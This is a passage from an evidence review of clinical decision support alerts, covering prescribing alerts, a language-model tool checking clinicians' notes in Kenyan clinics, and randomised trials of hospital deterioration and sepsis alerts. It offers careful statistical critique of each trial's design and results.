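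Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues ran a stronger test, a stepped-wedge trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, described in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (2024). Each unit began with its standard fixed-rule interaction alerts and switched, at a randomly assigned time, to alerts for a shorter list of drug combinations that are dangerous in intensive care. The analysis covered 9,887 patients. *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations* reports that patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations after the switch. Ameen Abu-Hanna, one of the researchers, argued for fewer and more relevant alerts in Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing high-risk drug combinations in the ICU*.

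This trial measured which drugs patients were given rather than which buttons doctors clicked, so its outcome is closer to harm than the Duke trial's. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a review in German, adds that staff more often monitored the risky combinations they did give, and that stays in intensive care became shorter. The shorter stays are encouraging but less certain, because the new alerts in a stepped-wedge trial come later on average than the old ones, and an analysis has to separate their effect from any general trend towards earlier discharge. The trial also compared a short list of alerts with a long one, so it doesn't show how either would compare with no alerts.

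The remaining option is to make alerts harder to override. In 2010 Strom, Schinnar and colleagues published a randomised trial, involving 1,981 clinicians, of the University of Pennsylvania's near-hard stop on prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened 111 times out of 194 (57%) with the block, against 20 times out of 148 (14%) in the control group, where clinicians saw no block.

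No other alert described here changed prescribing so much, but it also delayed treatment for four patients, which ended the trial. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The trial counted every abandoned order as a success, whether or not the patient needed the drug. Any trial that counts only changed orders has the same weakness, and it matters more when the alert is stronger.

### Alerts for orders that look unusual

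Alerts based on a table of drug pairs catch only the errors that someone anticipated when writing the table. For example, a doctor might mean to order an antihistamine but click on the next name in the list and order a diabetes drug for a man with normal blood sugar. No alert would appear if the dose was normal and the drug didn't interact with anything else he was taking.

Some medication alerts use machine learning. As *Better medicine through machine learning* explains, the software uses past records to estimate how likely each order is for a given kind of patient, and flags very unlikely orders. For example, it would flag a diabetes drug ordered for someone with normal blood sugar and no diabetes diagnosis, because almost no such patients get one. The best-known commercial system of this type is MedAware, from Israel.

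MedAware, software that checks prescriptions, rarely interrupts doctors. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* describes a study by Segal and colleagues in which MedAware checked 78,017 prescriptions during routine care and raised 282 alerts, or 0.4% of the prescriptions checked. Doctors stopped or changed 135 of the prescriptions that triggered alerts, nearly half. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, the older rule-based system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel produced almost 100 times as many alerts as MedAware, and MedAware's alerts were five times as clinically relevant.

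In Boston, researchers ran MedAware on records from two academic medical centres and got 10,668 alerts, 68.2% of which the existing software would not have raised. Reviewers checked a random sample against the charts and found that 92% of the alerts matched the data in the record and 79.7% were clinically valid. In an earlier, less favourable chart review by Gordon Schiff and colleagues, about three-quarters of the alerts were valid, and three-quarters of those were useful. That means a little over half of all the alerts were useful, which is still a far higher share than for most drug interaction alerts.

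These evaluations measure how often an alert is right and, at best, how often a doctor changes the order, but not how many errors the software misses. Measuring that would require checking a large sample of the prescriptions that raised no alert, which few people have done. Software that flags four orders in a thousand could be right nearly every time and still miss most errors. The preprint *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of such models. The systems that look for unusual orders often had a positive predictive value above 75%, but the studies did not systematically evaluate sensitivity, and few tested a model prospectively or on another hospital's patients.

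A more basic limit of flagging unusual orders is that they may be correct, as when a specialist treats a rare disease. This approach can also miss common errors. If the doctors at a hospital habitually give frail patients too much of a sedative, a model trained on their orders will treat the overdose as normal. Other developers train models on labelled errors, but the labels can be poor. Hêche and colleagues cite a model trained to predict which orders doctors would cancel, although only about 70% of the cancelled orders were true medication errors.

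The Boston study estimated that each alert could save more than $60 by preventing adverse events. That saving was calculated from what might have happened, not from a count of injuries avoided. Hêche and colleagues mention one prospective deployment with lower costs and shorter hospital stays, but otherwise describe the evidence as fragmented.

### A language model that checks the clinician's plan

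Both of these approaches rely mainly on structured entries such as drug names, doses and laboratory values. A large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text, can also read a clinician's notes, so it can comment on a diagnosis as well as a prescription. The largest tests of this have been at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and often works without a doctor to consult.

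Penda had tried simpler software first. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed-rule system from 2019 that gave reminders for some common conditions. Together with other efforts to improve care, the system raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but its rules did not cover many other conditions. In February 2024 Penda added a language model that clinicians could consult by pressing a button, but they used it in only about 60% of visits.

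The version that Penda studied in 2025, AI Consult, needs no button. When a clinician finishes typing in a field such as the diagnosis and moves on, the record system sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones. The accompanying instructions summarise local guidelines and give examples of serious and minor problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

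- Green means no concern, and the clinician sees a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can open it or carry on.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient. A box appears that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

Yellow is close to a passive display, and red is an interruptive alert. AI Consult makes no changes itself, unlike software that renews prescriptions on its own, and a clinician can acknowledge a red box without changing the plan.

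Much of the work went into the timing and thresholds of the alerts. Penda first tried checking the plan when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and felt awkward taking it back. Early versions also showed red alerts too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold and kept red for problems like missing vital signs. At one stage, acknowledging a red alert could trigger another check and another alert, repeatedly.

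The software can prompt a check that the clinician would have skipped. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who had listened to an infant's heart and heard a whoosh, a sign of a possible heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day, and credited AI Consult. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. One case can't show how often the software helps in this way, or how often it wastes a clinician's time.

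#### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The software ran silently for the other half, so the researchers knew which warnings those clinicians would have seen. The study covered 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know about the software, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits and marked clinically meaningful errors.

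| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction in main period | Visits per error avoided, main period |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 14% | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 14 |

The first-month reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors could easily be due to chance. Judging from the figures for the main period, the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to about 49%, so the physicians still found fault with nearly half of the treatment plans written with the software's help.

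In the first weeks, about 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Korom and colleagues attribute the lack of difference partly to slow software, which Penda fixed. Managers then began weekly coaching, chose a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool and told clinicians how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% with AI Consult and stayed at 40% without it. The improvement in the table is therefore the combined effect of the software and the managers' campaign.

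Clinicians who used the software also seemed to learn from it. The share of their visits in which its first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the share among other clinicians barely changed. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had begun to avoid mistakes before any warning came. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that were less likely to get a red response.

That ambiguity also affects the main result. The physicians rated notes, not patients, and AI Consult leads clinicians to write more. By the end, the typical note was 600 characters long with it and 490 without. A clinician who always asked about allergies but only now writes down the answer would appear to make fewer errors. Fuller notes can't explain the whole result, because the raters also found fewer incorrect diagnoses and unsuitable drugs, but they may explain why history-taking errors fell the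 most. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error. Since they didn't know who had used the software, their disagreements would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

Patients in the AI Consult group did not report clearly better results than the others. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Penda reached only about 40% of patients to ask. Whether patients seek care elsewhere is also a poor guide to whether their treatment was right. Those who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to do so than those who had not (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the drug.

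Staff filed safety reports on 12 patients, two of whom died. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, whose clinician did not have AI Consult. The software was running in the background and had raised several red alerts recommending a closer check of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have AI Consult. The software had recommended oxygen and another look at the infant's breathing. This was in the first month, when a display fault sometimes kept red alerts off the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable if a clinician had seen and followed the advice. Two deaths are too few to show whether the software affects mortality.

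OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and writing. Seven of the 18 authors worked there, and ten others worked for Penda, which had built the tool. Random assignment and blinded raters limit how far these interests could have affected the error rates. They offer less protection against bias in judgements the teams made themselves, such as the finding by Penda's quality staff that AI Consult's advice had harmed nobody.

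An earlier disagreement between two reviews gives some reason for caution about that finding. Penda's staff audited 100 responses from the 2024 version and rated none of them unsafe. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). If that were the true rate, an audit of 100 responses would almost certainly have found some, so the two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards or looked at rather different responses.

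#### The randomised trial that followed

A trial designed around patient outcomes began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and analysed 9,347 patients enrolled between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

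Treatment failure within 14 days, the main outcome, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but this difference was not statistically significant.

The raw figures slightly favour the control group while the adjusted ones favour the software, probably because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group and only 9% of the controls. If more patients do badly there whoever treats them, the raw comparison makes the software look worse than it is. The adjustment is sensible, but a result that changes direction with it is weak evidence of a benefit. The reported plausible range is from 13 fewer failures to one more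 per 1,000 patients.

"Treatment failure" included death, emergency care and a return visit with the same symptoms, but also an inappropriate prescription or a missed diagnosis. A fall in treatment failures would therefore not necessarily have meant fewer injuries.

The trial's findings about the notes were similar to those of the 2025 study. Experts who compared 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record highly when the clinician had AI Consult, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes this as better decision-making, but the specific decisions checked in the trial provide little support for that description. Correct use of antibiotics for fever, incorrect use of malaria drugs, new diagnoses of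 high blood pressure and referrals of malnourished children were all similar in the two groups, although some of these comparisons involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost four cents.

Clinicians often received good advice but didn't follow all of it. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the clinician's response justified only 28% of the time. Overriding alerts probably did more harm here than in the Boston intensive care units, where reviewers mostly agreed with the doctors rather than the software. The trial used no extra incentives or enforcement, whereas in the 2025 study errors in diagnosis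 and treatment clearly fell only after Penda began its campaign, so a trial with the same campaign might have found a larger effect.

The trial would still have been unlikely to show whether AI Consult affected deaths. Six patients died during the trial and 27 went to hospital. In the analysis, 14 patients with AI Consult and 17 without had died or gone to hospital within 14 days, a result compatible with anything from a 70% reduction in the odds to nearly a doubling. Two outside academics calculated that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The organisers considered the cost and decided not to extend the trial.

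## Do deterioration alerts save lives in randomised trials?

Researchers can measure an effect on deaths more easily for deterioration alerts than for prescribing alerts, because the patients being monitored for deterioration are much more likely to die. Six of the 9,347 patients in Penda's randomised trial died, compared with about 3% of the 60,055 hospital patients in a Saudi trial of sepsis alerts. The Saudi trial is one of four recent randomised trials of these alerts, which together covered about 147,000 patients or hospital visits. Three found lower mortality with the alert and one found no benefit. But the results of the two largest depend heavily on which deaths the researchers counted and how they adjusted for time.

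An alert can accurately identify patients at high risk of dying without reducing deaths. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013), 10.4% of the patients who set off an alert died, compared with 1.2% of the others, but notifying a nurse changed neither the share of flagged patients who went to intensive care nor the share who died. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, Kollef and colleagues (2014) sent the alerts to a rapid response team at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. The trial included 571 patients. Of those whose alerts reached the team, 17.8% went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of those whose alerts the software hid. Both trials used a statistical model derived from past patients rather than a fixed rule.

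### A coloured icon based on nurses' charting

The most striking result comes from CONCERN, a machine-learning model that estimates risk partly from how often nurses record observations. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives two examples of what the model detects. A nurse might check vital signs every two hours when the ward requires it only every six, or withhold a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is about 60 when it is usually about 90.

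Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested the model in 74 units, including ordinary wards and intensive care units, at four hospitals in the northeastern United States. They randomly assigned 37 units to show a green, yellow or red icon, updated hourly, beside each patient's name, and the other 37 to usual care. Nurses and prescribers saw this passive display on the patient list when they logged in, and could double-click the icon to see the reasons for the score. Hospital policies on when to call for help stayed the same in both groups, so a red icon didn't require anyone to act.

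Each health system ran the trial for a year, between October 2020 and October 2022, and the analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. Patients died in 181 of 33,024 stays with the icon (0.55%) and 265 of 27,869 without it (0.95%). NEJM Journal Watch puts this at one fewer death for every 250 patients. The risk of death at any given moment of the stay was about 36% lower with the icon (hazard ratio 0.644, 95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778). Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more likely with the icon. The average stay was 6.6 days with the icon and 7.2 days without it, a difference of about 9%, although Rossetti and colleagues' summary gives 11.2%.

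Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* also says the trial found that CONCERN detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods, but Rossetti and colleagues take that figure, 42 hours, from earlier work on the model. The trial compared the icon with usual care, not with another score.

#### Which deaths counted

The 446 deaths are not all the deaths among these patients. The researchers followed each patient only until the first of five events, and the counts for those events add up exactly to the number of stays in each group:

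| First event | With the icon | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge, with none of the events below | 30,754 | 25,521 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 |
| Death | 181 | 265 |
| **Total** | **33,024** | **27,869** |

A patient who developed sepsis on Monday and died on Thursday is counted in the sepsis row. Statisticians call this censoring, meaning that a patient stops contributing to the analysis at a certain point, whatever happens later. Censoring introduces little bias when the censored patients have about the same risk as those who remain. Here the risks clearly differ, because a patient who has just gone to intensive care is far more likely to die than one still on the ward. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025, and the death rates NEJM Journal Watch gives for the published version are the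 same first-event figures.

Extra transfers could therefore hide deaths. Suppose a man on a ward without the icon dies on Tuesday night. On a ward with the icon, a doctor sees his red score and moves him to intensive care on Tuesday afternoon, where he dies on Wednesday. The table then has one fewer death and one more transfer, even though he dies in both cases.

At the usual-care rates in the table, the icon group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. It had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers than that. The adjusted hazard ratios instead give about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more transfers. The extra transfers could therefore explain the whole reduction in deaths only on the adjusted figures, and only if nearly every extra patient transferred then died, which is very unlikely.

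Patients who had sepsis or a cardiac arrest first could also have died later. Including transfers, each group had about 2,085 patients whose first event was not death. If 15% of them died later in both groups, total mortality would be about 1.5% with the icon and 2.1% without it. The difference would disappear only if about 24% of them died later in the icon group and 15% in the other. Censoring therefore probably exaggerates the benefit but is unlikely to have created all of it. A count of all hospital deaths in each group would show how much of the benefit remains.

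The exclusions may be a more serious problem. Rossetti and colleagues left out patients who received an order for comfort care or against resuscitation before any of the trial's events. A red icon might prompt a doctor to ask a dying patient what care he wants. If the patient chooses comfort care and dies two days later, he is left out of the analysis. On a ward without the icon, the doctor might never ask, and the same patient's death would be counted. Such conversations would be good for patients, but the exclusions would then make the icon appear to save lives that it had not saved.

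#### Whole wards and moving patients

The researchers could not easily have shown the icon for some patients and hidden it for others on the same ward. The same nurses and doctors look after both, and seeing one patient's score might change how they watch another. Trials of ward alerts therefore usually randomly assign whole wards, not individual patients, a design called a cluster-randomised trial.

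This has a cost. Patients on the same ward share staff and habits, so 800 patients from one ward provide less information than 800 patients from 800 wards. A standard formula estimates how much less:

effective number of patients = actual number ÷ [1 + (average number per ward − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between units. CONCERN had an average of about 823 stays per unit. If ρ is 0.001, its 60,893 stays provide as much information as about 33,000 independent ones. If ρ is 0.01, they provide as much as about 6,600.

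Rossetti and colleagues write that all their analyses accounted for clustering, but their confidence intervals match those from a calculation that ignores it. If every death is independent, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is roughly √(1/181 + 1/265), or 0.096, which gives the published interval of 0.53 to 0.78. The same calculation reproduces the intervals for sepsis and for transfers to intensive care. Perhaps the units barely differed once the model had adjusted for patients' characteristics, or the correction did not work as intended. With a ρ of 0.001, the interval for deaths would be about 0.50 to 0.83, which still shows a clear benefit. With a ρ of 0.01, it would be about 0.36 to 1.14, and the result could be due to chance.

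Patients also moved between units, which weakened the random assignment. The researchers attributed each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of the 12-hour shift in which it occurred. If a patient spent four days on a ward with the icon, had a planned operation, and then went to an intensive care unit without it and died there, the death could be counted in the usual-care group. The usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the icon group nine, so moves in this direction were probably more common than the reverse. Usual-care patients also had slightly more long-term illness. The hazard ratio hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for both differences, which is reassuring, but adjustment cannot account for unmeasured differences.

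### A fixed rule for sepsis

SCREEN, a trial in five Saudi hospitals, is about as large as CONCERN but tested a much simpler method. Its alert used the quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (qSOFA), a fixed rule that gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state, and fired when a patient had at least two points within 12 hours. This rule misses many people. For example, the woman recovering from bowel surgery, whose NEWS2 total of 6 was high enough to require an urgent review, would not trigger the alert because she would get only one point, for taking 22 breaths a minute.

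According to NEJM Journal Watch, the alert went to the patient's nurse and physician, who were expected to acknowledge it and document their response. Unlike the CONCERN icon, it came with a set course of action, with the record guiding staff through a bedside assessment and recommending steps such as a lactate test, blood cultures, fluids and antibiotics. The same rule ran on the comparison wards without alerting staff.

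Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues designed SCREEN as a stepped-wedge trial, in which wards switched from silent to visible alerts. It ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and the final analysis covered 43 wards. Critical Care Reviews, which appraises clinical trials, reports that 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) had died in hospital by day 90 with visible alerts, and 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) with silent ones. After adjustment for ward and time, the relative risk of death with visible alerts was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93), or about one fewer death for every 206 patients.

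HealthDay based its headline, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024), on the adjusted result. But before adjustment, the two groups died at almost exactly the same rate, so the 15% reduction comes entirely from the adjustment.

#### How equal death rates become a 15% reduction

Visible alerts came later on average than silent ones, as the new alerts did in the Dutch intensive care trial. If patients become sicker over the course of such a trial, the alert group will be sicker too. Suppose an alert prevents 15% of deaths throughout, while the risk of death without it rises from 3.2% in the first half of the trial to 4.2% in the second:

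| Invented example | Silent alerts | Visible alerts |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 256 deaths in 8,000 patients (3.2%) | 54 in 2,000 (2.7%) |
| Second half | 84 in 2,000 (4.2%) | 286 in 8,000 (3.6%) |
| **Whole trial** | **340 in 10,000 (3.4%)** | **340 in 10,000 (3.4%)** |

The totals are identical even though the alert helped in both halves. A model that adjusts for time compares wards with and without the alert in the same period, so it recovers the 15%.

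Something like this probably happened in SCREEN. The Covid-19 pandemic began a few months into the trial, and 11.8% of the patients with visible alerts had Covid-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. Weakened immune systems were also more common among patients with visible alerts (22.7% against 15.8%). The raw comparison was therefore biased against the alert. The researchers had planned the adjustment in advance.

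The adjustment is right only if the pandemic affected the wards in roughly the way the model assumes. Suppose that in one month a hospital sent most of its Covid-19 patients to wards that had not yet switched to visible alerts. The wards with visible alerts would have had fewer deaths that month, which could have made the alert look more effective than it was. The opposite pattern would have hidden a benefit. The hospitals also turned some wards into intensive care units during surges, and the researchers excluded the data from those periods. Critical Care Reviews rates the trial's internal validity as moderate, partly because the mortality result is sensitive to these modelling assumptions.

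The treatment that patients received raises another doubt. Among patients who triggered the rule, visible alerts increased the share given intravenous fluids within 12 hours from 6.8% to 14.4%, new antibiotics during the ward stay from 72.2% to 80.8%, and lactate tests within 12 hours from 10.3% to 14.2%. If the alert saved one life for every 206 patients, it prevented about 143 deaths. But among the 4,299 patients who triggered visible alerts, roughly 320 extra patients received prompt fluids and 370 received antibiotics. Preventing about one death for every two or three extra patients treated would be an implausibly large effect for either treatment. The alerts might also have helped by making staff watch patients more closely, or by bringing forward treatment that they would have received anyway. These counts can't show either effect, and they are not adjusted for time.

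#### Harms in the same trial

Several serious events became more common with visible alerts, according to Critical Care Reviews:

| Event | Visible alerts | Silent alerts | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to the cardiac arrest team | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
| New *Clostridioides difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |

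Dialysis increased the most in absolute terms. The adjusted figure implies about seven more patients per 1,000 received it, compared with about five fewer deaths per 1,000. Giving more patients antibiotics would be expected to increase infections with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and often takes hold after antibiotics kill other gut bacteria.

The other two increases are harder to interpret. Perhaps some patients survived because of the alert and then needed dialysis, and perhaps staff who had seen an alert were quicker to call the arrest team. The adjustment also may not have fully allowed for how much sicker the later patients were, in which case the harms would be smaller than they look and the mortality benefit probably larger. But anyone who trusts the model enough to believe the fall in deaths can't simply dismiss the rise in dialysis, since both figures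 were adjusted for time.

Some secondary results were favourable. Fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure (adjusted relative risk 0.86), and new infections with drug-resistant bacteria were less common (adjusted odds ratio 0.88). Admissions to intensive care did not clearly change.

### A warning from a heart tracing

A Taiwanese trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), avoids most of the problems with counting deaths and adjusting for time. It tested a machine-learning model that predicts a patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Physicians in the intervention group received a report on the ECG and a warning message if the patient's risk was above the 95th percentile of the model's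 reference population. About 10% of emergency and hospital patients exceeded that threshold, rather than 5%, because they were sicker than the reference population.

Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the control group had died from any cause. That is about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a hazard ratio of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The researchers counted deaths up to a fixed day, so an alert could not improve the result just by prompting a patient's transfer to intensive care before death. They also studied the two groups at the same time. These features make this the most convincing of the three favourable results, although the upper end of the interval is so close to 1 that a few more deaths in the alert group would have made the difference statistically insignificant.

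The benefit was concentrated among patients with a high-risk ECG (hazard ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.90), as one would expect if the warnings caused it. High-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care. Low-risk patients triggered no warnings, so a large benefit among them would have suggested that something other than the alert was responsible.

A more dramatic finding, that deaths from heart disease in high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2% (hazard ratio 0.07), deserves less weight. If about a tenth of the patients in each group were high-risk and the groups were similar in size, that is roughly 19 deaths against two, which would explain the wide confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.56. A 93% reduction would also be surprising for an alert that only identifies a patient as high-risk. The model's score predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis as well as from heart disease,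 so it may be detecting serious illness in general. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet clear how the alert reduced deaths.

The researchers also have a financial interest in the software. Their institution licensed the algorithm to Quanta Computer, a Taiwanese manufacturer, and 13 of them may profit from its use outside Taiwan's military hospitals. This matters less for a count of deaths than for a judgement about the quality of care. A bigger limitation is that all the results come from the patients of 39 physicians in one country, and doctors at other hospitals may respond differently to the same message.

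### A risk display that made no clear difference

The fourth trial took place at the University of Virginia, on an 85-bed ward for patients with heart disease or recent heart surgery. In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 10,422 hospital visits to either a display of the patient's changing risk or usual care. The system, CoMET, used predictive models based on continuous heart and breathing monitoring. Like the CONCERN icon, it was passive and required no response.

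Under the trial's protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, staff were to chart the score and mention it on ward rounds as part of the daily routine. The hospital also ran a substantial education programme.

The primary analysis showed no difference between the groups in hours free of deterioration over the 21 days after admission. Deterioration meant death, cardiac arrest, emergency surgery, emergency insertion of a breathing tube or emergency transfer to intensive care. Among the patients who deteriorated, those with the display had more event-free hours first, but the difference was not statistically significant. The score did identify patients with more complicated stays. Those with a large spike in risk stayed an average of 6.8 days, compared with 3.4 for the others. As in the 2013 trial, useful information about risk did not lead to better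 outcomes.

The trial's main weakness is that clinicians moved patients between groups. The researchers randomised by room, and clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of beds with the display. The researchers censored those patients when they moved. Keim-Malpass and colleagues report a significant movement of sicker patients towards the display beds. Each time such a patient left a bed without the display, the usual-care group lost someone likely to deteriorate, so it looked healthier than it should have. This would tend to hide a benefit. The moves also suggest that clinicians wanted the display for the patients who worried them most.

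The trial was also too small to rule out a useful effect on deaths alone. If 1% of patients died under usual care, two groups of about 5,200 would have 52 deaths without the display and about 34 with it, assuming a reduction as large as the one reported for CONCERN. That difference would barely reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, even before allowing for the clustering of patients by room. The Virginia result is therefore weak evidence against the CONCERN result, but stronger evidence that a display can fail to bring the expected benefit even when a hospital trains its staff to use it.

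### Why the results might differ

| Trial | Source of the warning | What clinicians received | Expected response | Deaths per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | Machine learning on nurses' charting | Coloured icon | None | 5.5 with the icon, 9.5 without; first events only |
| SCREEN | Fixed rule on three bedside signs | Alert to nurse and physician | Acknowledge, assess, consider treatment | 32 with visible alerts, 31 with silent ones; about 5 fewer with alerts after adjustment |
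| Taiwan | Machine learning on an ECG | Report and warning message | Left to the physician | 36 with alerts, 43 without |
| Virginia | Predictive models using continuous monitoring | Display of changing risk | None | No clear difference |

The SCREEN and Virginia results are consistent with the idea that alerts work when hospitals require a response and fail when they don't. CONCERN is an exception, since it required no response and reported the largest relative reduction of all. Either a passive display can work in the right circumstances or the CONCERN result is mostly an artefact. We can't tell which from these trials, because none of them compared the same warning with and without a required response.

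A better explanation may be that warnings help more when they give the recipient new information. CONCERN can alert a doctor to a nurse's worry that the doctor has not yet heard about. The Taiwanese model found a risk of death in ECGs that physicians might otherwise have considered unremarkable. On the Virginia ward, many patients were already on heart monitors and the staff specialised in heart disease, so the staff may already have known most of what the display could show them. However, SCREEN does not fit this explanation well either, because its alert used three signs that nurses had already recorded. Any benefit must have come from getting people to act on those signs.

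The more complex software did not consistently do better. Machine learning produced both the largest reported benefit and the null result, and a three-item rule produced a reduction about as large as the one in Taiwan. For sepsis, a fixed rule has the best randomised evidence. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, finds that the evidence on mortality for machine-learning sepsis alerts still rests on non-randomised studies. A hospital that buys a machine-learning sepsis model can't use SCREEN as proof that the product saves lives, because the trigger, and probably the response, would differ from those in the trial.

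Censoring and exclusions may also have inflated the benefit in CONCERN, while the movement of sicker patients may have hidden a benefit in the Virginia trial. The true effects of the two displays could therefore differ much less than the published results do.

Combining studies doesn't remove such problems. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered early warning systems for clinical deterioration significantly improve patient outcomes*, pooled studies of machine-learning warnings and concluded that these systems benefit patients. They found shorter hospital stays overall but longer stays in intensive care, and no statistically significant change in transfers to intensive care. A pooled death rate, however, depends on how each trial counts deaths. If one trial counts every death within 90 days and another counts only patients who die before any other event, their average doesn't correspond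 to any outcome a hospital could expect.

There are also few good trials to pool. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) notes that most studies in intensive care develop models without testing them prospectively. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes another large trial, planned in South Korea. It will use a stepped-wedge design at several hospitals to test machine-learning software that predicts cardiac arrest on general wards. The research team includes staff of VUNO, a Korean medical software company. The trial's result will need adjusting for time, as SCREEN's did, and will be easier to trust if the death rates differ before adjustment.

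## What happened when hospitals put deterioration alerts into routine use?

Most hospitals that adopt a deterioration alert switch it on everywhere without running a trial. They later compare the patients who had it with another group, usually earlier patients or patients whose alerts nobody answered. In seven such evaluations from the US, Canada and South Korea, deaths, or the odds of death, were 15% to 35% lower with the alert. But a poor comparison group can produce a difference of that size even when the alert has no effect.

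### Before the alert and after it

A before-and-after comparison mixes the alert's effect with the effects of everything else that changed between the two periods. The later patients may be less ill, the hospital may have hired more nurses, or staff may have started recording diagnoses differently. Researchers can adjust for these changes only if they have data on them.

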